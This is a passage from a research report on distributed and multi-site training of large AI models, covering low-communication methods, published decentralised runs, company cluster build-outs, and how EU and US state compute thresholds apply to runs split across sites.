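New learners can join in the same way, so a developer can use spare capacity for as long as it is available. In one experiment, Douillard and colleagues started with four learners and doubled the number for part of the run. Training took 75% of the original time. A synchronous run with the same extra chips saved no time, because moving the model to the new chips and exchanging gradients with them took as much time as the extra chips saved.

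### Google's results

The figures in the announcement by Douillard (2026), *Decoupled DiLoCo*, are a mixture of real training and simulation.

| Measure | Synchronous training | Decoupled DiLoCo | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a 12-billion-parameter run over four US regions, on 2–5 Gbit/s | 1 | more than 20 | Real |
| Bandwidth needed between eight data centres | 198 Gbit/s | 0.84 Gbit/s | Simulated |
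| Useful time under heavy failures | 27% | 88% | Simulated |
| Average benchmark score | 64.4% | 64.1% | Real |

The 12-billion-parameter run, with eight learners in the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains, is the best evidence that the method works over real distances. The speed comparison is less informative. Douillard and colleagues themselves call it "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a synchronous run would have reserved more bandwidth.

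The benchmark scores appear to come from a smaller model than the one trained over real distances. In the paper, a 5-billion-parameter model trained synchronously on a trillion tokens averages 64.4% over the text and vision tests, and the versions trained with Decoupled DiLoCo score between 64% and 65%. The experiment over real distances is therefore mainly evidence about speed rather than quality.

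The bandwidth figures are for a model with 5 billion parameters, training steps of one second and chips that compute 95% of the time. Without rounding to 4 bits, Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 Gbit/s, so the exchange schedule reduces the bandwidth by a factor of 60 and the rounding reduces it by another factor of about 4. Google found that the model's error rose by 0.09% with 4 bits and by 32% with 2 bits, which leaves little room for rounding further.

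Google's failure figures come from a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, so one fails every 26 seconds. The 27% is for a run that stops completely at each failure. A synchronous run that can continue without the failed chips, roughly as Meta's does, reached 58%, which is the fairer comparison with 88%. Epoch AI's 10 GW design would face failures about as often, and synchronous training had no good way to handle them. Decoupled DiLoCo provides one, though Google has tested it on thousands of real chips, not millions.

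### Model quality and the number of copies

Charles, Teston and colleagues at Google (2025) also studied how DiLoCo behaves as models grow, in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They fitted separate scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size and other settings, for DiLoCo and ordinary data parallelism. To their surprise, the formulas predicted that DiLoCo would often produce the better model from the same amount of data. The prediction held when they trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, and DiLoCo needed less than a hundredth of the communication that data parallelism did.

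Other results are less favourable. *AutoLoCo* (2026) reports an error of 2.723 for synchronous training and 2.802 for DiLoCo in a small-scale test. The paper's own method, which adjusts the time between exchanges during training, reached 2.784 with 73 exchanges instead of 100. Douillard and colleagues also mention an outside study in which a version of DiLoCo did worse than ordinary training.

Scale may explain some of the disagreement. When Douillard and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 26 billion tokens, synchronous training scored slightly higher than Decoupled DiLoCo on text tests, at 55.1% against 54.4%. With 1.3 trillion tokens, Decoupled DiLoCo scored slightly higher, at 64.9% against 64.5%. But in another comparison, of models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, its average on vision tests was lower at every size, by up to about 2 percentage points. Several people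 worked on both Google studies, so the claim that DiLoCo improves with scale still needs independent confirmation.

More copies make the method less efficient. Using results from Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI calculates that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as reducing training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, the penalty for N copies is 1.5 raised to the power log₈ N:

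| Copies | Compute needed for the same quality |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 times |
| 8 | 1.5 times |
| 23 | 1.8 times |
| 10,000 | 6 times |

Epoch AI calls its figure for 10,000 copies naive, and the table's figures are not measurements. The table could be consistent with Google's good results if DiLoCo starts with an advantage that shrinks as copies are added. Google's experiments with Decoupled DiLoCo show a similar tendency. Going from 8 to 16 learners made the models slightly worse, although it raised useful time in the failure simulation from 88% to 93%. Douillard and colleagues expect larger models and more data to reduce this loss of quality.

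When a company can afford good links, even a modest compute penalty counts against low-communication training. If DiLoCo needed 1.8 times the compute across the 23 sites in Epoch AI's 10 GW design, the company would do far better to buy the fibre and accept the small delay of synchronous exchange. The case for low-communication training is stronger when a developer can't arrange dedicated links in advance, wants to use spare chips in many places or loses too much time to failures. According to Epoch AI, fault tolerance and the reuse of older hardware are a main reason Google and Meta study these methods.

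### The largest published runs

The largest decentralised, low-communication run with a detailed public account produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how at least 70 participants trained it over the internet on 1.1 trillion tokens. The run was open to anyone with suitable hardware, and each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. At most 20 participants contributed to any one round. The average was about 17, who together had at least 136 chips.

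The participants trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds. To make the updates small enough, they used SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo that divides the outer gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block. This shrinks a block from 131,072 bits (at 32 bits per number) to 896, a factor of 146. Each participant also keeps a record of what it left out and adds most of that to its next update. This correction may be why 2 bits were enough here but not in Google's tests.

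The reported bandwidth looks wrong. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads. At those speeds, uploading a compressed update of about 16 Gbit would take more than two minutes, and downloading updates from 17 participants would take about nine. Seventy seconds would be plausible if the limits were in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times higher. In that case the run needed connections of about 4 Gbit/s, similar to those in Google's test and much faster than most home connections.

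The table compares Covenant-72B with two earlier decentralised runs and with a model that Meta trained conventionally in 2023. The compute column uses the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 32.7% |
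| Consilience (first run) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B (one cluster) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B slightly beats Llama 2 on this test with less compute, but trails it by roughly 4 to 5 points on three of the other six tests. The two models' developers used different data and training recipes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the low-communication method. It does show that such runs can produce competent models.

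0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, disputes the record. It says in a press release that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over 1 Gbit/s connections. The company doesn't state the number of training tokens there, so readers can't calculate the compute, and it promises to publish the weights of only a retrained version. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article from July 2026, still treats the 72-billion-parameter model as the record.

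Either way, decentralised runs use far less compute than frontier models. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's extra duties begin. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that decentralised runs of up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP used around 1,000 times less compute than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute in the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against 5-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up after about five and a half years.

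Epoch AI doubts that they will meet this decade, mainly because volunteers and start-ups would struggle to gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have supplied about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A large company already has the chips, but it is not yet known whether the methods still work with models many times larger than any in the published tests.

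### Fitting the model at each site

DiLoCo requires every participant to hold a full copy of the model. Training also requires storing at least two more numbers per weight for the inner optimiser, so the 3-trillion-parameter model needs 18 terabytes or more at 16 bits per number. A 10 MW data centre with about 8,000 H100s has some 640 terabytes of chip memory and could hold this easily, but a participant with eight chips could not.

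Smaller participants can split one copy of the model between them, but the data passed from layer to layer then has to cross the slow links. This is easier with large models because doubling a layer's width doubles its output but quadruples its computation, so the chips spend longer computing for each bit they send. The start-up Pluralis also compresses the output by up to 100 times. Fair Observer reports that in June 2026 Pluralis ran training for an 8-billion-parameter model across thousands of chips, some of them in gaming computers. Splitting the model lets far more people take part in training, but so far only for models much smaller than Covenant-72B.

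### Reinforcement learning over several sites

Everything so far concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely.

Writing the attempts and updating the weights are separate jobs. A site that only writes attempts needs to receive a recent copy of the weights and send back text. It computes no gradients and exchanges nothing with the other writing sites. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the weights total 512 Gbit and take just over four minutes to send at 2 Gbit/s. A thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each, at 4 bytes per token, total 0.32 Gbit and take a fraction of a second to send back.

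In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the sites that write attempts don't need the latest weights. They often use a version that is 2 to 5 updates old, so they can keep writing while the next version downloads. If a site fails, the run loses some attempts, but the other sites don't have to stop. The writing sites also need less memory because they don't store the optimiser's data.

Writing attempts takes up much of the chips' time, because a model produces text one token at a time and its speed depends more on memory than on arithmetic. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, the largest decentralised example that Epoch AI found, the sites that wrote attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the weights. About 80% of the compute could therefore sit behind slow links, while the rest had to be tightly connected. The share depends on the method. INTELLECT-2, for example, had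 to write more attempts because it discarded groups of them that gave no useful training signal.

Kryś and colleagues also consider this later stage of training particularly suitable for scattered hardware. INTELLECT-2 is stronger evidence that decentralised training is workable than that it improves the model. The group cites independent tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to perform worse than the model it started from, but could not tell whether the cause was the decentralised set-up or a more general weakness of reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect went back to a centralised cluster for the larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

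## Which multi-site clusters exist and why they are built

The largest developers often can't fit a training run into one cluster, though a start-up like Prime Intellect still can. They have therefore linked buildings on one campus, campuses tens of kilometres apart and, most recently, regions hundreds of kilometres apart. Meta has trained frontier models across several buildings, and Google has trained them across several sites. Microsoft has linked two sites in different parts of the United States and announced that it can train a model across both, but it has not named a model trained this way.

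Companies use these words loosely in their announcements. Meta, for instance, calls five or more buildings in one location a "region", which would count as one site in this report.

### Meta's five-building clusters

Meta first spread its training over several buildings because one building did not have enough power. Each of its data centre buildings typically has a few tens of megawatts at most, according to Meta's history of its infrastructure. In 2023 it designed a cluster to use all the power in one building and built two, with 24,000 H100s each. Its researchers wanted a cluster about ten times larger, so Meta cleared five neighbouring buildings of their existing work and, within months, turned them into one cluster of 129,000 H100s. Nearly all the growth came from joining buildings, since about 26,000 H100s per building was only slightly more than in the earlier clusters.

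Meta does not name the model it trained on this cluster. It was probably Llama 4, since Li and colleagues report that Meta's jobs on about 100,000 GPUs in several buildings began with that model. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes the network for clusters of this size. Meta's engineers linked every building directly to every other. Inside the buildings, they cut the oversubscription between zones from 1:7 in the Llama 3 network to 1:2.8.

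Newer chips use more power, so fewer of them fit in a building. *Meta's GB200 cluster*, part of Lockwood's public notes on supercomputers (2026), lists a Meta cluster with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips in five buildings of 30 MW each. Each chip takes about 1.8 kilowatts of the supply, so a building has room for only 16,600. A GB200 does far more computation than an H100, but a developer who wants a given number of chips now has to connect more buildings.

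All of these buildings stand on one campus, so neither cluster is a multi-site cluster in the sense used here.

### Prometheus

Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, started the same way and has outgrown its campus. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that it now has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings. Meta has completed the first phase and used it to train Muse Wonder, its newest family of frontier models. At full size, Prometheus is to have about a million GPUs and draw about 1 GW.

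Five ordinary Meta buildings supply only a small fraction of a gigawatt. Meta therefore added weatherproof tents, which are quick to put up, and space in nearby data centres run by other companies. According to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*, which summarises Meta's technical account, some of the connected buildings are more than 100 km apart. This does not show that Meta trained Muse Wonder over links that long. Meta had earlier said that the whole cluster was in "a single larger region".

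Each building has its own network, and a layer of very large switches, called backend aggregation, passes traffic between buildings. The chips in a building can typically send about 4.5 times as much data as the links to this layer can carry, so the training software has to keep most of its traffic within each building.

Long cables also require switches with a lot of memory. When a switch is about to overflow, it sends a stop signal to the sender. Over 100 km, that signal takes half a millisecond to arrive, and the last data sent before the sender stops takes another half a millisecond to reach the switch. At 800 Gbit/s, the switch has to store the resulting millisecond of data, about 100 megabytes for each port, or lose packets.

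Meta gives 16 to 48 Pbit/s per pair of regions as an example of what backend aggregation can carry. At the 51 Tbit/s per fibre pair in Epoch AI's 10 GW design, that would take roughly 310 to 940 fibre pairs. This capacity is at least 500 times what the three-site version of Colossus would need to exchange its gradients. The range describes the network's design and is not a measurement of Prometheus, but it suggests that Meta wants links that can carry much more than an occasional exchange of weights.

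### Google's Gemini models

*Gemini* (2023) reports that Google trained the frontier model Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, on its own TPUv4 chips in "multiple datacenters". Google split each copy of the model within a SuperPod, a tightly connected group of 4,096 chips, and used data parallelism between SuperPods. It found its network fast enough for ordinary synchronous training.

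Lockwood quotes Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, as saying that Google trained Gemini "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". This is more specific than "multiple datacenters", which could mean neighbouring buildings.

Google used the same approach for its 2025 models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes synchronous training over several pods of 8,960 newer chips each, at least 17,920 chips in total, in more than one data centre. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Previously, each failure would have stopped training for ten minutes or more while the system waited for healthy machines. This run resumed on the remaining chips after tens of seconds, at about 97% of normal speed.

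The chips training Gemini 2.5 spent 93.4% of the time computing. About half of the remaining time went to rearranging the work after failures, and the other half to rare cases in which the rearranging did not succeed. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives a comparable figure of 97% for Gemini 1.0, trained at a smaller scale. The lower figure for Gemini 2.5 therefore seems to come from failures rather than distance. Any waiting for distant sites was either small or included in what Google counts as computing time.

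Google gives no distances. The best indication comes from *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), a report by the semiconductor analysts SemiAnalysis. It identifies three Google campuses around Omaha and Council Bluffs, about 15 miles (24 km) apart, and a fourth about 50 miles (80 km) away in Lincoln, Nebraska. Google was upgrading the fibre at the sites around Council Bluffs, and SemiAnalysis expected the four campuses to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. It expected three more campuses around Columbus, Ohio, to reach 1 GW by the end of 2025.

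Those forecasts do not establish which campuses trained which model, but they make it plausible that Google's multi-site training mainly spans tens of kilometres. A signal takes 0.8 ms to travel through 80 km of fibre and back, compared with 21 ms in NVIDIA's test.

### GPT-4.5 and the other developers

It is less clear whether OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several sites. In OpenAI's own discussion of the project, its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that the model needed more compute than was available in one cluster, so the company "had to go to multicluster training" (transcribed in Lockwood, *GPT 4.5*). One campus can hold several clusters, so his remark alone does not prove that the run used several sites. Kryś and colleagues nevertheless classify the run as training at many locations.

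Lockwood also points to an OpenAI paper on the electricity demand of training, which mentions jobs that fill "multiple datacenters in the same grid". Datacenters in the same grid can still be far apart, since a single synchronised grid serves most of the United States and Canada east of the Rocky Mountains, including both Wisconsin and Atlanta.

Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Anthropic was also carrying out plans to train across several campuses. xAI is expanding near its existing Colossus cluster in Memphis. Broadband Breakfast's *Big Tech Data Centers* (2026) carries a news agency report that xAI will spend $20 billion on a data centre in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. The two sites are close enough for synchronous training, but the announcement is not evidence that xAI trains models across them.

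### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Microsoft has publicly gone furthest in linking sites across regions. Its first Fairwater site is in Wisconsin, and the second, near Atlanta, began operating in October 2025. GeekWire puts the distance between them at roughly 700 miles (1,130 km), slightly more than in NVIDIA's test. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network, the AI WAN, that connects the sites, and a site design that can combine hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Microsoft has put 120,000 miles of fibre into the network, some of it new and some that it bought years ago for other purposes.

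Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said in a 2025 speech that the AI WAN could carry up to 400 Tbit/s. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the sites should support models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. For a model with 100 trillion parameters, the gradient at 16 bits per number is 1.6 Pbit. With two sites, each has to send that amount once per step, which takes 4 seconds at 400 Tbit/s. If a step lasts 20 seconds, as at Meta, most of the transfer could happen while the chips compute. However, Guthrie's figure is for the whole network, and the capacity between Wisconsin and Atlanta may be lower.

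A synchronous run across the two sites is plausible based on the arithmetic, but Microsoft does not name any model in its announcements that it or OpenAI trained that way. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud platform, described a need to "train across multiple regions, and nobody's really run into that problem yet". According to him, Microsoft built the link for runs that would soon be necessary.

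The link between sites is also useful when no single training run spans them. Microsoft lists pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data production as jobs that it can assign to different sites. It could do all of a model's pretraining in Wisconsin and generate the attempts for reinforcement learning in Atlanta, which would need only a small fraction of the bandwidth of a run split between the two. An announcement of "training across sites" could refer to either arrangement, though they place very different demands on the network.

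Other plans and claims involve similar or greater distances. Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* reports that Meta intends to scale its AI work over regions hundreds of kilometres apart. WhiteFiber, which rents out AI chips, claims to have linked two sites 52 miles (84 km) apart, though it is advertising its own service. In China, the builders of a network spanning 2,000 km claim that its computing centres can work together at 98% efficiency.

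A percentage like that is hard to interpret without knowing the model, batch size and number of chips. The Chinese figure could be accurate for a favourable workload and still be weak evidence about a frontier model.

| Cluster | Distance | Size | Link capacity | What it trained | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's H100 cluster | Five buildings on one campus | 129,000 GPUs | A third to an eighth of possible traffic between buildings | Probably Llama 4 | Meta; Li and colleagues |
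| Prometheus | Some buildings over 100 km apart | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs; 1 GW planned | Petabits per second | Muse Wonder, on the first phase | Lee and colleagues; Hardwareluxx |
| Google's TPU pods | Several sites, distance undisclosed | At least 17,920 chips for Gemini 2.5 | Undisclosed | Gemini Ultra and Gemini 2.5 | *Gemini*; *Gemini 2.5*; Kurian |
| OpenAI's clusters | Unclear; probably several sites | Unclear | Unclear | GPT-4.5 | Tootoonchian, in Lockwood |
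| Fairwater | About 1,130 km | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs per site | Up to 400 Tbit/s over the whole network | No model named | Microsoft; GeekWire |

No developer in these cases has confirmed training a frontier model across regions hundreds of kilometres apart. The confirmed runs at such distances are experiments, such as NVIDIA's test and Google's low-communication run over four US regions.

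### Power, time and spare capacity

Google, Meta and Microsoft all cite power as a reason for spreading out their clusters, and none of them claims that distance improves training. Google told Data Center Dynamics that using several sites allowed a larger cluster "because of space and power considerations". Meta (2025) attributed the large distances between its GPUs to power constraints in slides presented at a computer networking conference. Microsoft put its second Fairwater site so far from the first because of the availability of land and power.

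Part of the problem with power is how long a new supply takes to arrange. In February 2026, Meta began building a 1 GW campus in Lebanon, Indiana. Paul, in *Meta begins construction of $10 billion Indiana data center*, reports that it should open at the end of 2027 or in early 2028. Meta had to agree the supply with local utilities, and it is paying for upgrades to energy infrastructure. Clearing five existing buildings took only months because they already had grid connections. The New Albany site was also running ordinary web traffic until about two years before Lee and colleagues described it as a supercluster.

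A company in a hurry may therefore prefer several medium-sized sites that already have power to one large site that does not have it yet. Patel and colleagues list electricity, construction times, permits and regulation as reasons training at a single site was reaching its limits.

Linking sites also lets a company use capacity that would otherwise be too small or too old for a frontier run. Epoch AI's 10 GW design would draw on the spare output of 23 gas power plants. Microsoft connects its Fairwater sites to its earlier AI supercomputers so that a customer can use old and new machines together. The developer can give the slower machines a smaller share of each batch or use them to generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

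Synchronous training also makes a cluster harder for the grid to supply, because all the chips compute at once and then wait at once, so the whole cluster's power demand rises and falls together. To smooth these swings, Microsoft gives the chips extra work during quiet moments, sets power limits in the GPUs themselves, and stores energy on site. Dividing a cluster between two sites halves the swing at each local grid connection. But if both sites are on the same grid and stay in step, that grid still has to absorb the full swing.

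Resilience is a limited reason to build a second site. A second site could protect a training run against a local power cut, but only if the software can drop the failed site and carry on, as Google's and Meta's systems can do with smaller groups of chips. Microsoft's Atlanta site is somewhat dependent on its grid because it has no backup generators or uninterruptible power supplies for the GPUs, but Microsoft expects the supply to be available 99.99% of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year.

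Faulty hardware stops training much more often. During the Muse Wonder runs, Lee and colleagues recorded one interruption for every 47,000 GPU-hours, which would be one every 28 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. They have since raised the figure to 54,000 GPU-hours, but a million GPUs would still be interrupted about every three minutes. More sites would not reduce that rate, so resilience is a better argument for low-communication training than for adding sites.

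### Why companies still want large campuses

Microsoft has made each Fairwater site as compact as it could. The buildings have two storeys so that engineers can stack racks above one another and shorten the cables between them. Liquid cooling allows about 140 kilowatts per rack. *Infinite scale* calls the speed of light a key bottleneck, although it also announces the linking of sites 1,130 km apart.

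The difference in bandwidth explains this. Each GPU in a Fairwater site has an 800 Gbit/s connection, so a hundred thousand of them could together send 80 Pbit/s, or 200 times what Guthrie claimed for the entire AI WAN. The same ratio for the links between Meta's buildings is between 3 and 8. Developers using one campus can therefore divide each new model differently, without being limited to data parallelism and pipelines. A single campus also needs one set of permits and one local team, and its operator doesn't depend on hundreds of kilometres of cable.

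Developers continue to invest in this kind of network. StationLM's *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network* (2026) summarises a podcast in which OpenAI engineers explain Multi-path Reliability Connection, a new protocol they designed to keep thousands of GPUs in a single data centre working together despite congestion and failures. This doesn't show how many sites OpenAI uses for a given model, but it indicates that the network within each site is still a hard problem.

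Single sites have also grown faster than would be expected if limited power were forcing companies to split clusters across sites. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 draws 1,246 MW, about four times what Colossus drew in March 2025 and more than Meta plans for all of Prometheus. Meta has also financed Hyperion, a 2 GW campus in Louisiana that it plans to bring online from 2028 and could later expand to 5 GW. A company that can get this much power in one place has little reason to split a training run of today's size.

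The need for several sites depends on whether training runs grow faster than campuses do. Russinovich expects them to, and says that training infrastructure already amounts to "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that". He speaks for Microsoft, which sells access to such a network but has also spent heavily on the assumption that he is right. The sites that Microsoft and Meta are linking are still mostly among their largest. Both companies build each campus as big as the local power supply allows before connecting it to another, so the multi-site clusters now under construction consist of a few very large sites rather than many small ones.

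## Thresholds that count the compute of a training run

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a threshold for the compute used in a training run. All four thresholds apply to the model, not to the place where a developer trains it.

### The wording of the four laws

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The model's "provider" (the company responsible for it, not the compute provider) must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The company can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, can also apply them to an equally capable model below the threshold.

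According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the threshold or it learns that the model will. Companies reserve chips well before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the run starts, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

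The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

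New York and Illinois use the same threshold. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original defined a large developer by compute. The amendment adopted California's revenue test instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* dates the signing of the Illinois law, SB 315, to July 2026. Of the three states, only Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

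| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties apply since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |

### Who has to add up the parts

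Suppose a developer splits a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP evenly over four sites. The whole run is twice the American threshold, but each site performs 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is half the threshold. (Each site's share would still be five times the EU threshold.) Someone who looked at only one site would conclude that the American laws did not apply, so the outcome depends on who has to add up the compute from all four sites.

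California's SB 53 applies to the developer, meaning a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. Because intention is enough, the developer is covered from the first training step. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies which only host other developers' models are not frontier developers under the New York act. A company that only rents out chips for training does not seem to be one either. If four cloud companies each own one of the four sites, none of them has to find out about the other three.

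The AI Act puts the duty to notify the Commission on whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. If company A commissions a model from company B, A has to notify and so needs B's compute figures.

The laws are less clear when several organisations train one model together. For a consortium, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider, but it decides case by case. In the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so four companies that each contributed 5 × 10^25 FLOP would count as one developer. SB 53 has no such definition, and although it counts affiliates' revenue as part of a company's own, it has no provision for adding their compute. On a literal reading, four sister companies could each claim to have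 used less than 10^26 FLOP. A court might well reject that claim, because SB 53 also covers whoever initiated the training and instructs courts to interpret it liberally.

Companies could also split a run by training the model one after the other. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If one company stops just short of 10^25 FLOP and an unrelated company adds just under a third of that, the model can be trained with up to 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP without either company having to notify anyone. This does not work if the second company is acting on behalf of the first, and the Commission could still designate the model.

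The guidelines require companies to include the compute behind any weights they merge or average. A developer using low-communication training, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, therefore cannot avoid a threshold by claiming that it trained four models and merely averaged them.

Decentralised runs already reach the lowest compute threshold in the guidelines. The Commission generally considers a text model to be general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP. INTELLECT-1 used only 6 × 10^22 FLOP, but Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10^23. Whoever places Covenant-72B on the EU market would therefore need at least a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, even if the model qualifies for the open-source exemptions. The coordinator of a run is the obvious party for the Commission to hold responsible, but if a run had no coordinator, it would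 be unclear whom to hold responsible.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The Commission accepts any method of estimation that is accurate to within 30% in the company's best judgement, and it describes two. The architecture-based method starts from the model and its data. For a large dense language model, training compute is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 1.1 trillion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens needs about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as the four-site run above. For a mixture-of-experts model, P should include only the parameters that each token uses. In Epoch AI's 10 GW design, a developer who entered all 72 trillion parameters instead of those 4 trillion would overestimate the compute by a factor of 18.

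The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s and U the share of that speed achieved in training. The guidelines use a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s for an H100. At 40% utilisation for 100 days, each of the four sites would need about 14,600 H100s to perform its 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The architecture-based method gives the same result however the developer divides the work, because the model and the data are the same wherever the chips are. The hardware-based method requires records from every site. If the sites have different chips, the guidelines tell companies to average the chips' peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type, and to use an average for utilisation. This can miscount the compute when the slower chips also have lower utilisation.

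Suppose one site has 30,000 H100s running at 50% utilisation and another has 30,000 A100s, each with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, running at 25%. Over 75 days, the first site performs 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the second 1.5 × 10^25, or 1.11 × 10^26 in total. Averaging the two sites' figures first gives a peak of 650.5 trillion FLOP/s per chip and a utilisation of 37.5%, which produce a total of 0.95 × 10^26. This error of 15% is within the Commission's margin, but it would put the run below the American threshold when it is actually above it. SB 53 does not prescribe a method. Calculating each site separately and adding the results avoids this error.

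The hardware-based method takes more work if chips join or leave during the run. Under the guidelines, companies divide the run into periods with a constant number of chips and add up the compute from each. Covenant-72B's participants could change from one 20-minute training round to the next, and outsiders could not easily see how well each participant's chips were used. The number of tokens would be much easier to track.

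Sites may also train at different numerical precisions. The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. A company using the hardware-based method therefore has to use each chip's peak speed at the precision used in training. On recent chips, that speed is much higher for 8-bit operations than for 16-bit ones.

Using more sites can push a model over a compute threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI calculated that low-communication training with eight copies needs 1.5 times the compute for the same quality. At that ratio, a model that would take 8 × 10^25 FLOP at one site would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at eight.

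The two methods also suit different observers. A cloud company knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, but usually not the size of the model or its dataset, which the developer knows.

### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning at other sites

Published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The laws count more than that, including the later stages of training, which are the easiest to move to distant sites.

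Under the guidelines, companies should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a company generates training data that it does not make public, it has to count the compute used to generate all of it, including the data it discards. For example, if it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. The guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning by name, but a model's attempts at problems are also private data generated for its own training, so the compute used to produce them probably counts too, wherever the company produces them.

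SB 53 and the Illinois bill mention reinforcement learning, along with fine-tuning and "other material modifications", but they do not specify whether this covers the compute used to write attempts or only the compute used to update the weights. Writing attempts took most of the compute in INTELLECT-2, so the answer can determine whether a law applies. A developer might spend 6 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining at one site, 1 × 10^25 on reinforcement-learning updates at the same site and 4 × 10^25 on writing attempts elsewhere. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP if the attempts count but 7 × 10^25 if they do not, in which case the model is not a frontier model. Including them seems the better reading, since reinforcement learning cannot take place without attempts to score.

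| Work done at another site | EU guidelines | California and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Part of pretraining | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Writing attempts for reinforcement learning | Not named; probably counts | Probably counts as reinforcement learning |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded data | Not named |
| Generating public synthetic data | Does not count | Not named |
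| Training a larger "teacher" model | Does not count towards the student | Not named |
| Evaluating the model | Does not count | Not named |

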